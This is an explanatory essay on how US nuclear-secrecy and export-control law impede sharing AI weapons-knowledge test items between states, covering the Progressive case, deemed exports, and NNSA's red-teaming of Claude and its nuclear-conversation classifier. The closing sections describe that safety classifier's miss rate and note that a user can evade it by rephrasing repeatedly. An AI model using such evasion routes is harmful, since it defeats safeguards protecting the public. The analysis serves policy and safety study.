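# Nuclear secrecy and export-control law as barriers to sharing AI test content between states

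## What an AI weapons-knowledge test contains and which laws cover it

AI weapons-knowledge tests measure how much an AI model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Large AI developers run these tests before they release a model, often with outside contractors and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often outperformed human experts in biology, though the models probably still lacked the critical skills for making a weapon.

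Suppose a group of states signs a treaty on dangerous AI models, covering any model that scores above an agreed level on an agreed test. Each state would want to check that the test is fair, and would have to run it on models at home or trust someone else to do so. But many of the people best placed to write the questions work in weapons laboratories and biodefence programmes, and their country's laws may forbid them to show those questions to the other parties, leaving some signatories bound by limits based on a test they cannot lawfully read.

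How serious a barrier these laws pose depends on which part of the test a party needs to see, which law covers that part, and who the party is.

### The parts of a test item

A test item is one unit of an AI evaluation and consists of a question or task, an answer key and scoring rules. Running the item on a model produces further material. Bloomfield and colleagues list some item formats that Anthropic has described, including short-answer questions, long conversations about weapon design, and multi-step tasks in which the model designs a pathogen sequence and drafts a matching laboratory protocol. The short-answer question below is enough to show the legal problem. It concerns an imaginary "process X" and contains nothing real.

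| Part | Placeholder | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Process X often fails at step 4. Why?" | That step 4 is the hard part |
| Answer key | "Impurity Q. Remove it with method R." | How to get past step 4 |
| Scoring rules | One point for Q, one for R, none for method S, a common mistake | The same, plus a dead end to avoid |
| Model transcript | Three pages of reasoning that end with Q and R | Unknown until someone reads it |
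| Item score | 2 out of 2 | Nothing alone; next to the transcript, that the transcript is correct |
| Overall result | 71% over 200 items, against an agreed level of 60% | How capable the model is |

The legal status of information depends mostly on what it enables someone to do, so the parts of a single test can be treated differently. It may be legal to share a question about textbook chemistry but not its answer key. A question can also give away sensitive information, since asking why step 4 fails reveals that it does. Scoring rules are easy to overlook and may reveal more than the answer key, because a good marking scheme lists partial answers and typical errors.

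Nobody can clear a transcript for release in advance, because nobody knows what the model will write. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model trained entirely on public data can still combine that data into what may count as new controlled information. A foreign partner who receives the transcripts and the item scores, but not the answer key, can also work out most of the official answers from the responses that earned full marks.

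### Classified, born secret or export-controlled

Under ordinary classification, information becomes secret only when the government acts to make it so. *AI “Born Secret”?* (Zhang and Henderson) describes such information as "born in the open". An authorised official must decide that disclosure would damage national security, and the government must own or control the information, which includes work that others do for it under contract. An official can therefore classify a set of questions written by a national laboratory, but cannot classify the same questions merely because they look alarming if a company's biologists wrote them on their own account.

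Restricted Data is the US legal category for information on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Under the doctrine known as "born secret", this information is classified from the moment it exists, regardless of who produced it or what sources they used. No official has to decide to classify it, and the government does not have to own it. Zhang and Henderson give the example of a Princeton undergraduate who works out such information alone, and whose notes are classified just as a weapons laboratory's would be.

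An AI company with no cleared staff could therefore write a classified test item by accident, and perhaps so could the model being tested. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a model's nuclear output would count as Restricted Data even if the model assembled it from public sources. They also suggest that if such information can be retrieved from a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the weights themselves might be born secret. If the model is closed and its developer can filter its outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be. They are predicting what courts might do, and they rely heavily on one 1979 order against a magazine, which they acknowledge is not binding. Still, a developer's lawyer would have to take the prediction seriously before the developer sent nuclear transcripts abroad.

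Export controls cover the large remaining category, unclassified know-how in private hands. Two sets of US rules matter most. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and related technical data. Bloomfield and colleagues give proprietary information on producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin as examples of what the EAR covers, and biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes as examples for the ITAR.

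Unclassified nuclear know-how has a separate export-control regime. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, excludes technology for producing special nuclear material where the Energy Department has exclusive control of its export. A CBRN test with a few questions on each subject could easily involve three departments.

Biology and chemistry have no counterpart to born secrecy. A privately written question about a pathogen is not automatically secret by law, however dangerous it may be. Export control also leaves Americans free to share it with each other, since BIS lists the transfer of technology between people in the United States as "not an export" so long as the recipient is not a foreign person. The biological and chemical parts of a test are therefore legally easier to share under a treaty than the nuclear part, because sharing them may require only a licence. They are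 also easier to leak, because the law does much less to stop the author of a question from publishing it.

### What counts as an export

The EAR and the ITAR both control information according to its use. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a US Defense Department page, reproduces the EAR definition of "technology" as information needed to develop, make, use, install, maintain or repair an item. It can take any form, including a conversation, a formula or a table. eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines the ITAR term "technical data" as information required for, among other things, the design, production, operation, testing or modification of defence articles. It also includes classified information about those articles. The same information can therefore be both classified and export-controlled, and declassifying it would not necessarily allow foreign readers to see it. "Controlled information"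 is a convenient name for know-how that needs authorisation before export under either regime.

These definitions clearly cover an answer key but are a poor fit for an overall result. Knowing that a model scored 71% does not help anyone to grow or build anything, and BIS states that information outside the definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR, with a minor exception for anti-boycott rules. The ITAR wording suggests the same, unless the result is itself classified. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that evaluation reports may be controlled, but their example is a report "documenting dangerous capabilities", which would normally quote or describe what the model produced. A score is probably safe to share on its own, but may well not be if illustrative transcripts are attached.

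A transfer that is "subject to the EAR" does not always need a licence. The requirement depends on the item, the destination and the recipient, and some biological technology can go to close allies without a licence.

An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The law also treats the release of controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Showing someone a screen or talking to them can count as release. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian, which legally counts as an export to Canada. BIS could not drop this rule on its own, because the statute behind the EAR, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 4801. Definitions*, includes such releases in its definition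 of "export".

BIS's rules restrict access to a file's contents more than the movement of the file. Sending unclassified technology abroad with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export under these rules, provided that nobody intentionally stores it in one of a listed group of countries. Giving a foreign person the means to decrypt it, knowing that this will release the contents, requires the same authorisation as giving them the contents. An encrypted, unclassified test could therefore be stored on a server in London without a licence, as long as nobody there could decrypt it.

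A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee or asylee. eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person* also includes companies not organised to do business in the United States, foreign governments and their agencies, and international organisations.

### Why the public-information exclusions rarely help

Neither the EAR nor the ITAR controls public knowledge. The EAR exclude unclassified technology that has been "published", meaning that its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further spread, for example in an open library or on a public website. The ITAR similarly exclude information in the public domain, as well as general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

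Posting a biological test item on the open internet would generally take it outside the EAR, while emailing it to one examiner abroad might need a licence. Test developers cannot make much use of this, because publication gives everyone the hazardous information. It also spoils the test, since later models may train on the questions and score well from memory. Publishing a nuclear item would not lift the restrictions on it, because born secrecy applies even to information that someone pieces together from public sources.

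The other exclusion is for fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* gives two university projects as examples: broadly published work on vectors for the typhoid bacterium, which qualifies, and work on anthrax under publication restrictions, which does not. A confidential weapons-knowledge test is like the anthrax project. Once a company decides to restrict its results, any technology in them becomes subject to the EAR, even if the work began as open research. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team, which a cautious test team might do.

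A third EAR exemption, for some technology released for "standards-related activity", does not cover know-how for producing dangerous pathogens. It covers mainly low-sensitivity technology, along with some encryption and satellite items, and applies to standards that are published or meant to be. A treaty test might otherwise seem to qualify, because "standards-related activity" includes procedures for checking whether a product conforms to a standard.

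The remaining option is to write tests only from uncontrolled information. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI helped to host, proposed that laboratories share CBRN datasets where this is legal. It also reported that many laboratories already avoided trouble with the ITAR by testing models on uncontrolled information, but it gives no figures, and the observation is three years old. The paper reasonably argues that these tests are useful because public information can be very hard to find, and a model might find it quickly. They look weaker as the basis for a treaty threshold, because they provide little evidence of whether a model can supply the steps missing from the public record, which are the steps that states most want to keep from spreading.

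### Who is asking to see it

The same answer key raises different problems for different readers, even though US law would call nearly all of them foreign persons.

If a British biologist working for an AI developer in San Francisco holds a green card, she is not a foreign person, and export controls do not restrict what her employer can show her. If she is on a work visa, each controlled item she reads is a deemed export. Her past citizenships may also matter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas the ITAR count every country whose citizenship she holds or has ever held. With either a green card or a visa, she would still need a security clearance to see classified items, and the US government ordinarily grants clearances only to citizens.

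An allied government's institute, such as UK AISI, is a foreign government body, and sending a file to it in London is an export in the ordinary sense. The two governments can deal with each other directly and use routes that a company cannot, including arrangements for exchanging classified material. Restricted Data would still need an agreement for cooperation, through which the US Atomic Energy Act allows nuclear information to go to another state. If the institute employs an Indian researcher, showing him US technology in London is normally a "deemed reexport" to India. The EAR make exceptions to this rule in several situations, including when the host government has given the employee a security clearance and the institute is itself authorised to hold the technology and has procedures to prevent diversion.

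An international body is the hardest case, and a treaty would most naturally create one. Its staff would come from many member states, possibly including some to which the United States would never license the material, and it would have to satisfy every member. Export rules depend first on which country will receive the know-how. If a secretariat reports to its whole membership, the recipients may include every country that has signed the treaty.

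## The 1979 Progressive case and the automatic secrecy of nuclear weapons information

The nuclear questions in a weapons-knowledge test are the hardest to share because of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Congress used the first version, passed in 1946, to extend the Manhattan Project's strict wartime secrecy into peacetime. Only one court has ruled directly on whether the government can use the Act to stop a private author from publishing, in a 1979 case that ended before a higher court could review it. Anyone deciding whether an AI test item is automatically secret, or "born secret", therefore has to work from the Act's wording and one judge's preliminary order.

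### What the Act forbids

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on special nuclear material and its use for energy. It makes no exception for information that is harmless, mistaken or already in print. "Design" includes the research behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and "research and development" includes theoretical analysis. A few pages of a model's reasoning could therefore count as Restricted Data even if they contain nothing like a blueprint.

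Read literally, this would cover a school textbook's chapter on reactors. Such chapters are legal because the government has declassified the information in them. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* requires the government to release whatever it decides people can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Energy Department now makes that decision in place of the Atomic Energy Commission, which the code still names. It shares the decision with the Defense Department when the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons. The stricter 1946 test allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect security at all. Quist points out that the Act lets officials release Restricted Data but doesn't let them place information in that category.

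As of July 2026, the Department of Energy's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) presume that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the director of the Office of Classification decides. But if someone in the United States generated the information privately, outside a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether it is Restricted Data, and cannot delegate the decision. Quist dates the first such decision to June 2001, when the Secretary ruled on private work on SILEX, a laser method for separating isotopes.

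This requirement is odd if information is secret from birth. An AI company's lawyer could argue that the company's nuclear questions are not Restricted Data until the Secretary signs a document. That argument would be risky, because the Act contains no such condition and the presumption of secrecy seems to apply in the meantime. The procedure would also be unworkable for model transcripts, because a single test run can produce thousands of them.

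The criminal offences in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data* differ mainly in the state of mind a prosecutor must prove.

| Act | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to any foreign nation | Life imprisonment |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose | Ten years and $50,000 |
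| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to any foreign nation | Life imprisonment |
| Communicating Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Present and former federal employees, soldiers, contractors, licensees and their staff | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

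The words "any foreign nation" make no exception for allies. Suppose a developer sends a secret answer key to UK AISI to help Britain test models. The developer has no wish to injure the United States, but arguably has reason to believe that the key will give a foreign nation an advantage. A prosecution may be hard to imagine, but a company's lawyers would still hesitate to approve the transfer because prosecutors could decide to bring charges up to ten years later.

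The insider offence in the last row requires no expected harm, though it carries only a fine. It covers contractors of any federal agency, and its wording does not require the secret to relate to the contract. An AI developer that sells its models to the government might therefore count as an insider.

Quist explains that the Act lets a person work out Restricted Data but forbids them to communicate it to anyone unauthorised. They might not even be allowed to keep it. Asking a model a nuclear question is therefore probably lawful, even if the answer turns out to be secret. The main legal danger comes from sending the transcript to a colleague or a foreign partner.

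The government does not have to wait for that to happen, because the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" break the Act. This injunction power is on the same page as the U.S. Code's ban on photographing nuclear sites, *Photographing, etc., of Commission installations; penalty*. The government used the power against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979.

### The case against The Progressive

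Before then, the government's requests had been enough to keep such information secret. In March 1950, Quist writes, the Atomic Energy Commission asked Scientific American to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies, along with the printing plates for the deleted passages. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to abandon private research on enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, and they did.

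Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works in an article for The Progressive, a magazine based in Madison, Wisconsin. He drew on public material and, according to Zhang and Henderson, on interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. Judge Warren recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) that the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the finished article to the department on 27 February 1979 with a letter asking it to verify the technical accuracy.

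Officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. They offered to help the editors rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March. Warren issued a temporary restraining order the next day.

The magazine argued that the article contained only what any diligent person could find, and that other countries either had the information already or could get it. The government replied that much of the material had never been public, and that even where the pieces were public, the article was dangerous because it presented together concepts that nobody had previously disclosed "in conjunction with one another". Bethe, whose own article the Commission had censored 29 years earlier, gave sworn evidence for the government that the design and operating concepts in the manuscript did not appear in the public literature, and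 that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them.

Warren sided with the government, with obvious discomfort. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner by steering it away from approaches that don't work. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an apparently elementary step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, which no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

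Lawyers and scholars often cite the case for the idea that public facts can form a secret when combined. Warren was sympathetic to that idea and stressed the skill it took to recognise which facts mattered. But his central finding was that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public realm. He therefore did not have to decide how the law would treat a new arrangement of facts that had all been published before, which is the harder question for AI.

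He also explained why the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, the classified history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish in 1971. Those papers were historical, he wrote, and the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment. In the Progressive case, a specific statute passed by Congress also applied. Above all, he weighed the consequences of ruling wrongly. Silencing the magazine by mistake would seriously damage free speech, but a later court could correct the error, whereas mistakenly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

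Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists, all with security clearances. No mediation took place, and by 28 March he had issued a preliminary injunction, which would hold until a full trial. He believed it was the first restraint of its kind on a publication in American history.

The case never went to a full trial. While it was on appeal, a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). The Progressive ran Morland's article as its cover story in November.

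Parker (2009) wrote in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent. That is true only in that other judges may find it persuasive; none of them has to follow it. The opinion is a trial judge's provisional view that the magazine would "likely" have broken the law. The case also suggests that the Act has limited power to keep information secret. The injunction held for about six months and failed when a second publisher obtained the material, and the publicity from the lawsuit almost certainly did not help keep it secret.

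### John Aristotle Phillips's bomb design

Three years before Morland's article, Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. Phillips, who described himself as a below-average physics student, wanted to show that almost any intelligent person could do the same, and that the government should therefore guard plutonium more carefully. Zhang and Henderson report that the government responded by classifying his work and making it illegal to distribute.

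Phillips illustrates the full reach of the born-secret doctrine better than Morland does, because he was a student working from open sources. His design is less conclusive as evidence that public information is enough to build a bomb, because nobody built the device. He showed that a student could produce a plausible design, but a reader without access to real weapons data would have struggled to tell whether it was a good one. An expert opinion on the paper might have been more useful to a foreign weapons programme than the paper itself.

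### Applying the law to a test item

In a nuclear version of the earlier imaginary item, "process X" is a step in making a nuclear weapon. Textbooks openly discuss the failure at step 4, but only the weapons laboratories know that impurity Q causes it. If the department has declassified the fact that step 4 causes trouble, only the question, not the answer key, can be sent abroad. This is true even if a physicist at an AI company works out the answer herself.

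The scoring rules' warning against method S is the kind of help Warren worried about when he wrote about blind alleys. A weapons laboratory's list of typical errors might save a foreign programme more time than some of the correct answers would.

Other test items contain no secret information. Suppose one journal has reported that impurity Q forms at high temperature, a second that it blocks step 4, and a third that method R removes it. An item asks the model to find and connect these facts, and the answer key lists them in order. Under the government's 1979 theory, the key could be Restricted Data even though each line has a public citation. Warren's order gives this theory some support but does not establish it, because he found new concepts in Morland's article. The Energy Department's regulations recognise classification "by association or compilation", so a developer could expect the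 department's reviewers to take the theory seriously.

Compilation is a problem for whole tests as well as for single items. Two hundred individually harmless questions may together reveal which steps of a process experts consider difficult and in what order those steps arise, and a reviewer who clears the questions one by one can miss this. A treaty body that receives parts of the test from several countries may also assemble information that none of them would have sent.

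Quist reads the Act as treating nuclear information from foreign countries as Restricted Data too. A test item written in a French laboratory might therefore become restricted when it reaches an American reviewer, who could then be unable to discuss it with a third country that had not seen it.

### How grading can disclose a secret

Day's letter in effect asked the Energy Department to check the accuracy of Morland's article. The department has a policy against doing that. Its bulletin, the Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), forbids people with access to classified information to comment on such information when it appears in public. A comment is any activity that would help an unauthorised person find the information, or would confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. The regulations still include a "no comment"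 policy, and Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, uses nearly the same definition in security training that EFCOG has posted online.

The policy makes sense because the public literature on nuclear weapons mixes good information with bad. In his findings on Morland's article, Warren noted that public sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but none correctly described the type the United States used. Part of the secret was therefore which of the published ideas was right.

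Grading an answer as right or wrong can reveal the correct one. Suppose the literature offers eight equally plausible explanations for the failure at step 4. A reader who picks one has a one-in-eight chance of being right. If a weapons expert marks it correct, the reader is no longer uncertain and has gained three bits of information (since 2³ = 8). If the expert marks it wrong, seven candidates remain. A reader who can keep submitting explanations will know the answer after at most seven marks, without seeing the answer key.

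Even a total score can reveal whether a single answer is right. If a model scores 142 on a 200-item test with one point per item, the tester can change only the answer to item 57 and resubmit. If the score rises to 143, the new answer is right; if it falls to 141, the old one was. If it stays at 142, both are wrong, assuming the item has only one correct answer. An overall result is fairly harmless if a country receives it once, but much less so if the country can resubmit as often as it likes and see the exact total each time.

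Several of the department's detailed rules fit AI tests surprisingly well:

- Cleared staff may not annotate a public document to show that a classified passage is accurate. If they do, they must have the annotated copy reviewed and protect it accordingly. A tick beside a paragraph of a model's answer is an annotation of this kind.
- They may collect public documents on a broad subject such as centrifuges, but may not limit the collection to documents that contain classified information. A set of test questions that a laboratory chose because every public answer touches on a secret would have the same defect.
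- The department warns that saying "no comment" selectively can itself confirm a secret. If American reviewers release 190 questions to a treaty partner and withhold ten, the partner learns where to look, particularly if it can guess the missing topics from the numbering or the syllabus.

The policy covers only the open literature, so it does not apply to a confidential transcript unless someone publishes the text. That does not help much, because a graded transcript containing Restricted Data is itself a classified document. The policy also applies only to people with authorised access. A physicist who has never held a clearance can grade nuclear answers without violating it, but the grades will be less reliable and therefore less revealing. Grades from people with clearances would be the most useful to a treaty, but these people have the least freedom to share them. This was a practical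 constraint when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's Claude models.

A no-comment policy can be hard to maintain once a dispute begins. To obtain the injunction in 1979, the government had to argue in open court that Morland had got important things right. Warren wrote in his public findings that the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed on the overall construction of a hydrogen bomb than anything previously published. The lawsuit thus gave Day much of the verification he had asked for.

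### Whether AI outputs and weights can be born secret

Zhang and Henderson base their prediction about model outputs on the reasoning in the 1979 case. A model that answers a question about bomb design does roughly what Morland did when he collected scattered public facts and presented them together. The developer may be liable for communicating the result. Zhang and Henderson add that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

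Zhang and Henderson doubt that a developer could defend itself by arguing that it had no reason to believe anyone would use the answer to hurt the United States. The Progressive's editor swore that publication would benefit the country, and Warren still found that the magazine had reason to believe the opposite. He seems to have inferred the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the information. AI developers would be in a weaker position than the magazine, because they regularly publish warnings about the dangers of their own models. A prosecutor could, for example, quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that its models were getting substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

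This gives companies a perverse incentive not to test their models for nuclear knowledge, because honestly reporting the results creates evidence against them, and a company that never tests can claim ignorance. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a regular procedure for evaluating models, partly because informal conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories but will not work for everyone else.

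Their argument about outputs is fairly strong as a reading of the statute, which covers "all data" and does not require a human author. It is weaker on the facts, because an answer that repeats declassified physics is not Restricted Data, and one that is confidently wrong may be of little use to anyone. The developer would need someone with access to the secret answers to tell which kind a transcript contains, and that person's verdict might itself be classified. They expect trouble to become more likely as models approach the ability of a physics undergraduate such as Phillips, a level that the leading models have since passed.

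The case for treating a model's weights as born secret is more speculative. No one can read a bomb design directly from the weights, as they could from a page. Zhang and Henderson's test is whether users can retrieve the information. Open-weight models fare worst under it, because anyone can download and modify them and filters do little to protect them. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would count, but it is hard to see how a court would identify those weights, because a network spreads what it has learned across many parameters. The statute gives some support for treating weights as born secret. Its criminal provisions cover any item "involving or incorporating Restricted Data" and list a "model" among those items, although Congress presumably had physical models in mind in 1954.

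A deeper difficulty arises when the secret is a combination of public facts. A model may have learned three such facts about process X without connecting them, so the secret answer comes into existence only when a user asks the right question and the model works it out. Calling the weights secret in that case is a little like classifying Phillips himself before he wrote anything. Retrievability is a sensible practical test, but taken to its limit it would cover any model that is good enough at physics, whatever its developer had removed from the training data.

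If only a model's outputs can be secret, states could still exchange models under a treaty, though they would have to take care with nuclear transcripts. If the weights can be secret, a state could not lawfully send some models to a foreign inspector for testing, even if the test included no nuclear questions.

### Prior restraint and the First Amendment

The Energy Department has itself called the born-secret doctrine controversial, mainly because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that American courts presume prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens, to be unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government must do more than cite national security. It must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its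 people, a standard from the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher's doubts about the Atomic Energy Act's legal footing deserve weight because they want governments to restrict dangerous AI and regard the Act as a useful precedent.

Warren thought that Morland's article met the standard. A higher court might have disagreed, because Warren also found that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists. If some unnamed country needed years to build one, the harm would not obviously be "immediate". The government would have a much weaker case against most single test items than against a complete account of how the bomb works, but it could have a stronger one against a full set of nuclear answer keys written and checked by weapons scientists.

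Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, as an amplified form of that person's speech, but not the model's weights, which are instructions to a machine and which nobody discusses parameter by parameter. They draw on the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged a requirement to get an export licence for his encryption program. A district court treated his program as speech, but the appeals court, by their account, distinguished object code, which only machines read, from source code. The case also ended without a Supreme Court ruling.

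Taken with Zhang and Henderson's argument, this means the Act applies most naturally to a model's outputs, where the constitutional defence is strongest, and least naturally to weights, where there may be hardly any. A developer that published a model's nuclear answers would have a real First Amendment case, but one that released the weights would have a better chance arguing that the Act does not cover them.

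The classic objections to prior restraint concern publication, so they apply less clearly to sending a confidential test to a foreign partner. The magazine could say that it was informing citizens about a public question, which is harder for a developer that emails an answer key to one foreign institute and takes care that nobody else sees it. The more relevant precedents favour the government. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 decision in which a federal court upheld the indictment of an engineer for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, rejecting his argument that code is speech. They also discuss a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. An allied government is very different from a terrorist group, but the decision suggests that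 courts will accept some limits on whom Americans may teach.

The government could also avoid the prior-restraint problem by prosecuting after disclosure, but it rarely does so under the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for passing Israel about 150 documents, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of a violation of the Act. One reason for this reluctance is that a trial may force the government to reveal more secrets or confirm leaked ones. An AI developer's risk of prison for sharing a test item in good faith is therefore probably small. Its risk of losing government contracts, clearances and goodwill may be more important, and the First Amendment offers less protection against those losses.

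A Supreme Court ruling against born secrecy would do little for exchanges between governments. It would free magazines and AI companies to publish what they had worked out for themselves, but it would not help a weapons laboratory, because a federal agency has no free-speech right to assert against an Act of Congress. The laboratory's nuclear test questions would also presumably remain classified in the ordinary way. Under the Atomic Energy Act's policy on control of information, as codified in the U.S. Code, the United States will not exchange Restricted Data with other nations, except under an agreement for cooperation, until an international arrangement has established enforceable safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy.

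## How US nuclear officials tested Claude without releasing classified questions

The US government can lawfully test a company's AI model against secret nuclear knowledge by keeping the questions in a secure computer environment and bringing the model there. NNSA staff have tested Anthropic's Claude models this way since 2024. The published accounts mention no foreign participants, so the arrangement is not a precedent for sharing a test between states. But NNSA faced a similar problem, because it had to give something useful to people who could not see the test.

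### From secret questions to a list Anthropic could read

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April, which meant trying to make it break its own rules by helping with a nuclear weapon. A pilot programme, due to run until February 2025, also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) in a top secret environment. Its later documents date the formal partnership to February 2024, so preparing for the tests probably took a couple of months.

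Inside such an environment, officials with clearances can ask about classified subjects and compare the answers with what they know. A copy of Claude presumably had to run there too, since the questions would otherwise have left the environment. Axios reports only that Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use.

The developer learns very little from this kind of testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, NNSA gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance". After a year of red-teaming, the two sides therefore began work on a classifier that Anthropic could build and keep. It sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones, much as a spam filter sorts email.

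The table follows Anthropic's account of each step, though its last column is partly inference.

| Step | What NNSA received | What Anthropic received | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA red-teams Claude | Access to the models | High-level metrics and guidance | NNSA's questions and detailed results |
| NNSA writes a list of risk indicators | Nothing new | The list and some example prompts | Anything too sensitive for the list's classification level |
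| Anthropic builds the classifier | Nothing | Nothing | Users' conversations |
| Anthropic tests the classifier | Invented prompts and the classifier's scores | NNSA's check of the labels, and feedback | Users' conversations and classified information |

The indicators distinguish conversations that may be about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic needed examples to test whether its classifier had learned the distinction, but using real conversations would have exposed its customers, and NNSA's own test questions might have been classified. So Anthropic used the example prompts to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic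 made changes, and they repeated the process.

This check resembles the kind of grading that can disclose a secret, but the expert has the easier task of judging whether a conversation is concerning. If a weapons expert labels conversations about all eight explanations for the failure at step 4 of process X "concerning", the labels don't reveal which explanation is right, only that the government worries about people who ask. That may still be sensitive, since it suggests which subjects matter, but it is much less informative. The labels would reveal more if the indicators were so precise that they flagged only the correct explanation.

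Anthropic's announcement describes the list without reproducing it. The company says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it, but this does not necessarily mean that the list is unclassified or that foreigners may read it. Anthropic also promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic founded the Forum with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies are all American, but they employ many foreign nationals, and Google DeepMind is based in London. If the list contains controlled information, even sharing it within the Forum could involve exports.

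The arrangement therefore produced two different tests. NNSA's red-teaming measures what Claude can do for a weapon-maker, and almost nothing from it can leave the secure environment. The synthetic prompts are much easier to share, but they measure how well a filter recognises suspicious conversations. A treaty covering models above a certain level of nuclear capability would need results like those from the red-teaming.

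### The classifier's scores

Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful synthetic prompts, raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The company does not say how many prompts were harmful, but the three figures are enough to work it out. If *h* is the harmful share, then:

0.948*h* + 1 × (1 − *h*) = 0.962

This gives *h* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%. Allowing for rounding in the published percentages, the true share is probably between 71% and 75%. A set of exactly 300 prompts would contain about 219 harmful ones and 81 benign ones. The classifier would have caught 208 of the harmful prompts, missed 11, and labelled all the benign ones correctly. These counts are inferred from the percentages, and FedScoop reported "more than 300" prompts, so the real counts were slightly higher.

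The overall accuracy figure depends heavily on this mix. With the same detection rate, the classifier would have scored 97.4% on a set that was half harmful and 99.9% on one that was 2% harmful, so the detection rate is more informative. A miss rate of about one in twenty is respectable for a filter that is one safeguard among several, but the filter will do little to stop a determined user who can rephrase a question many times.

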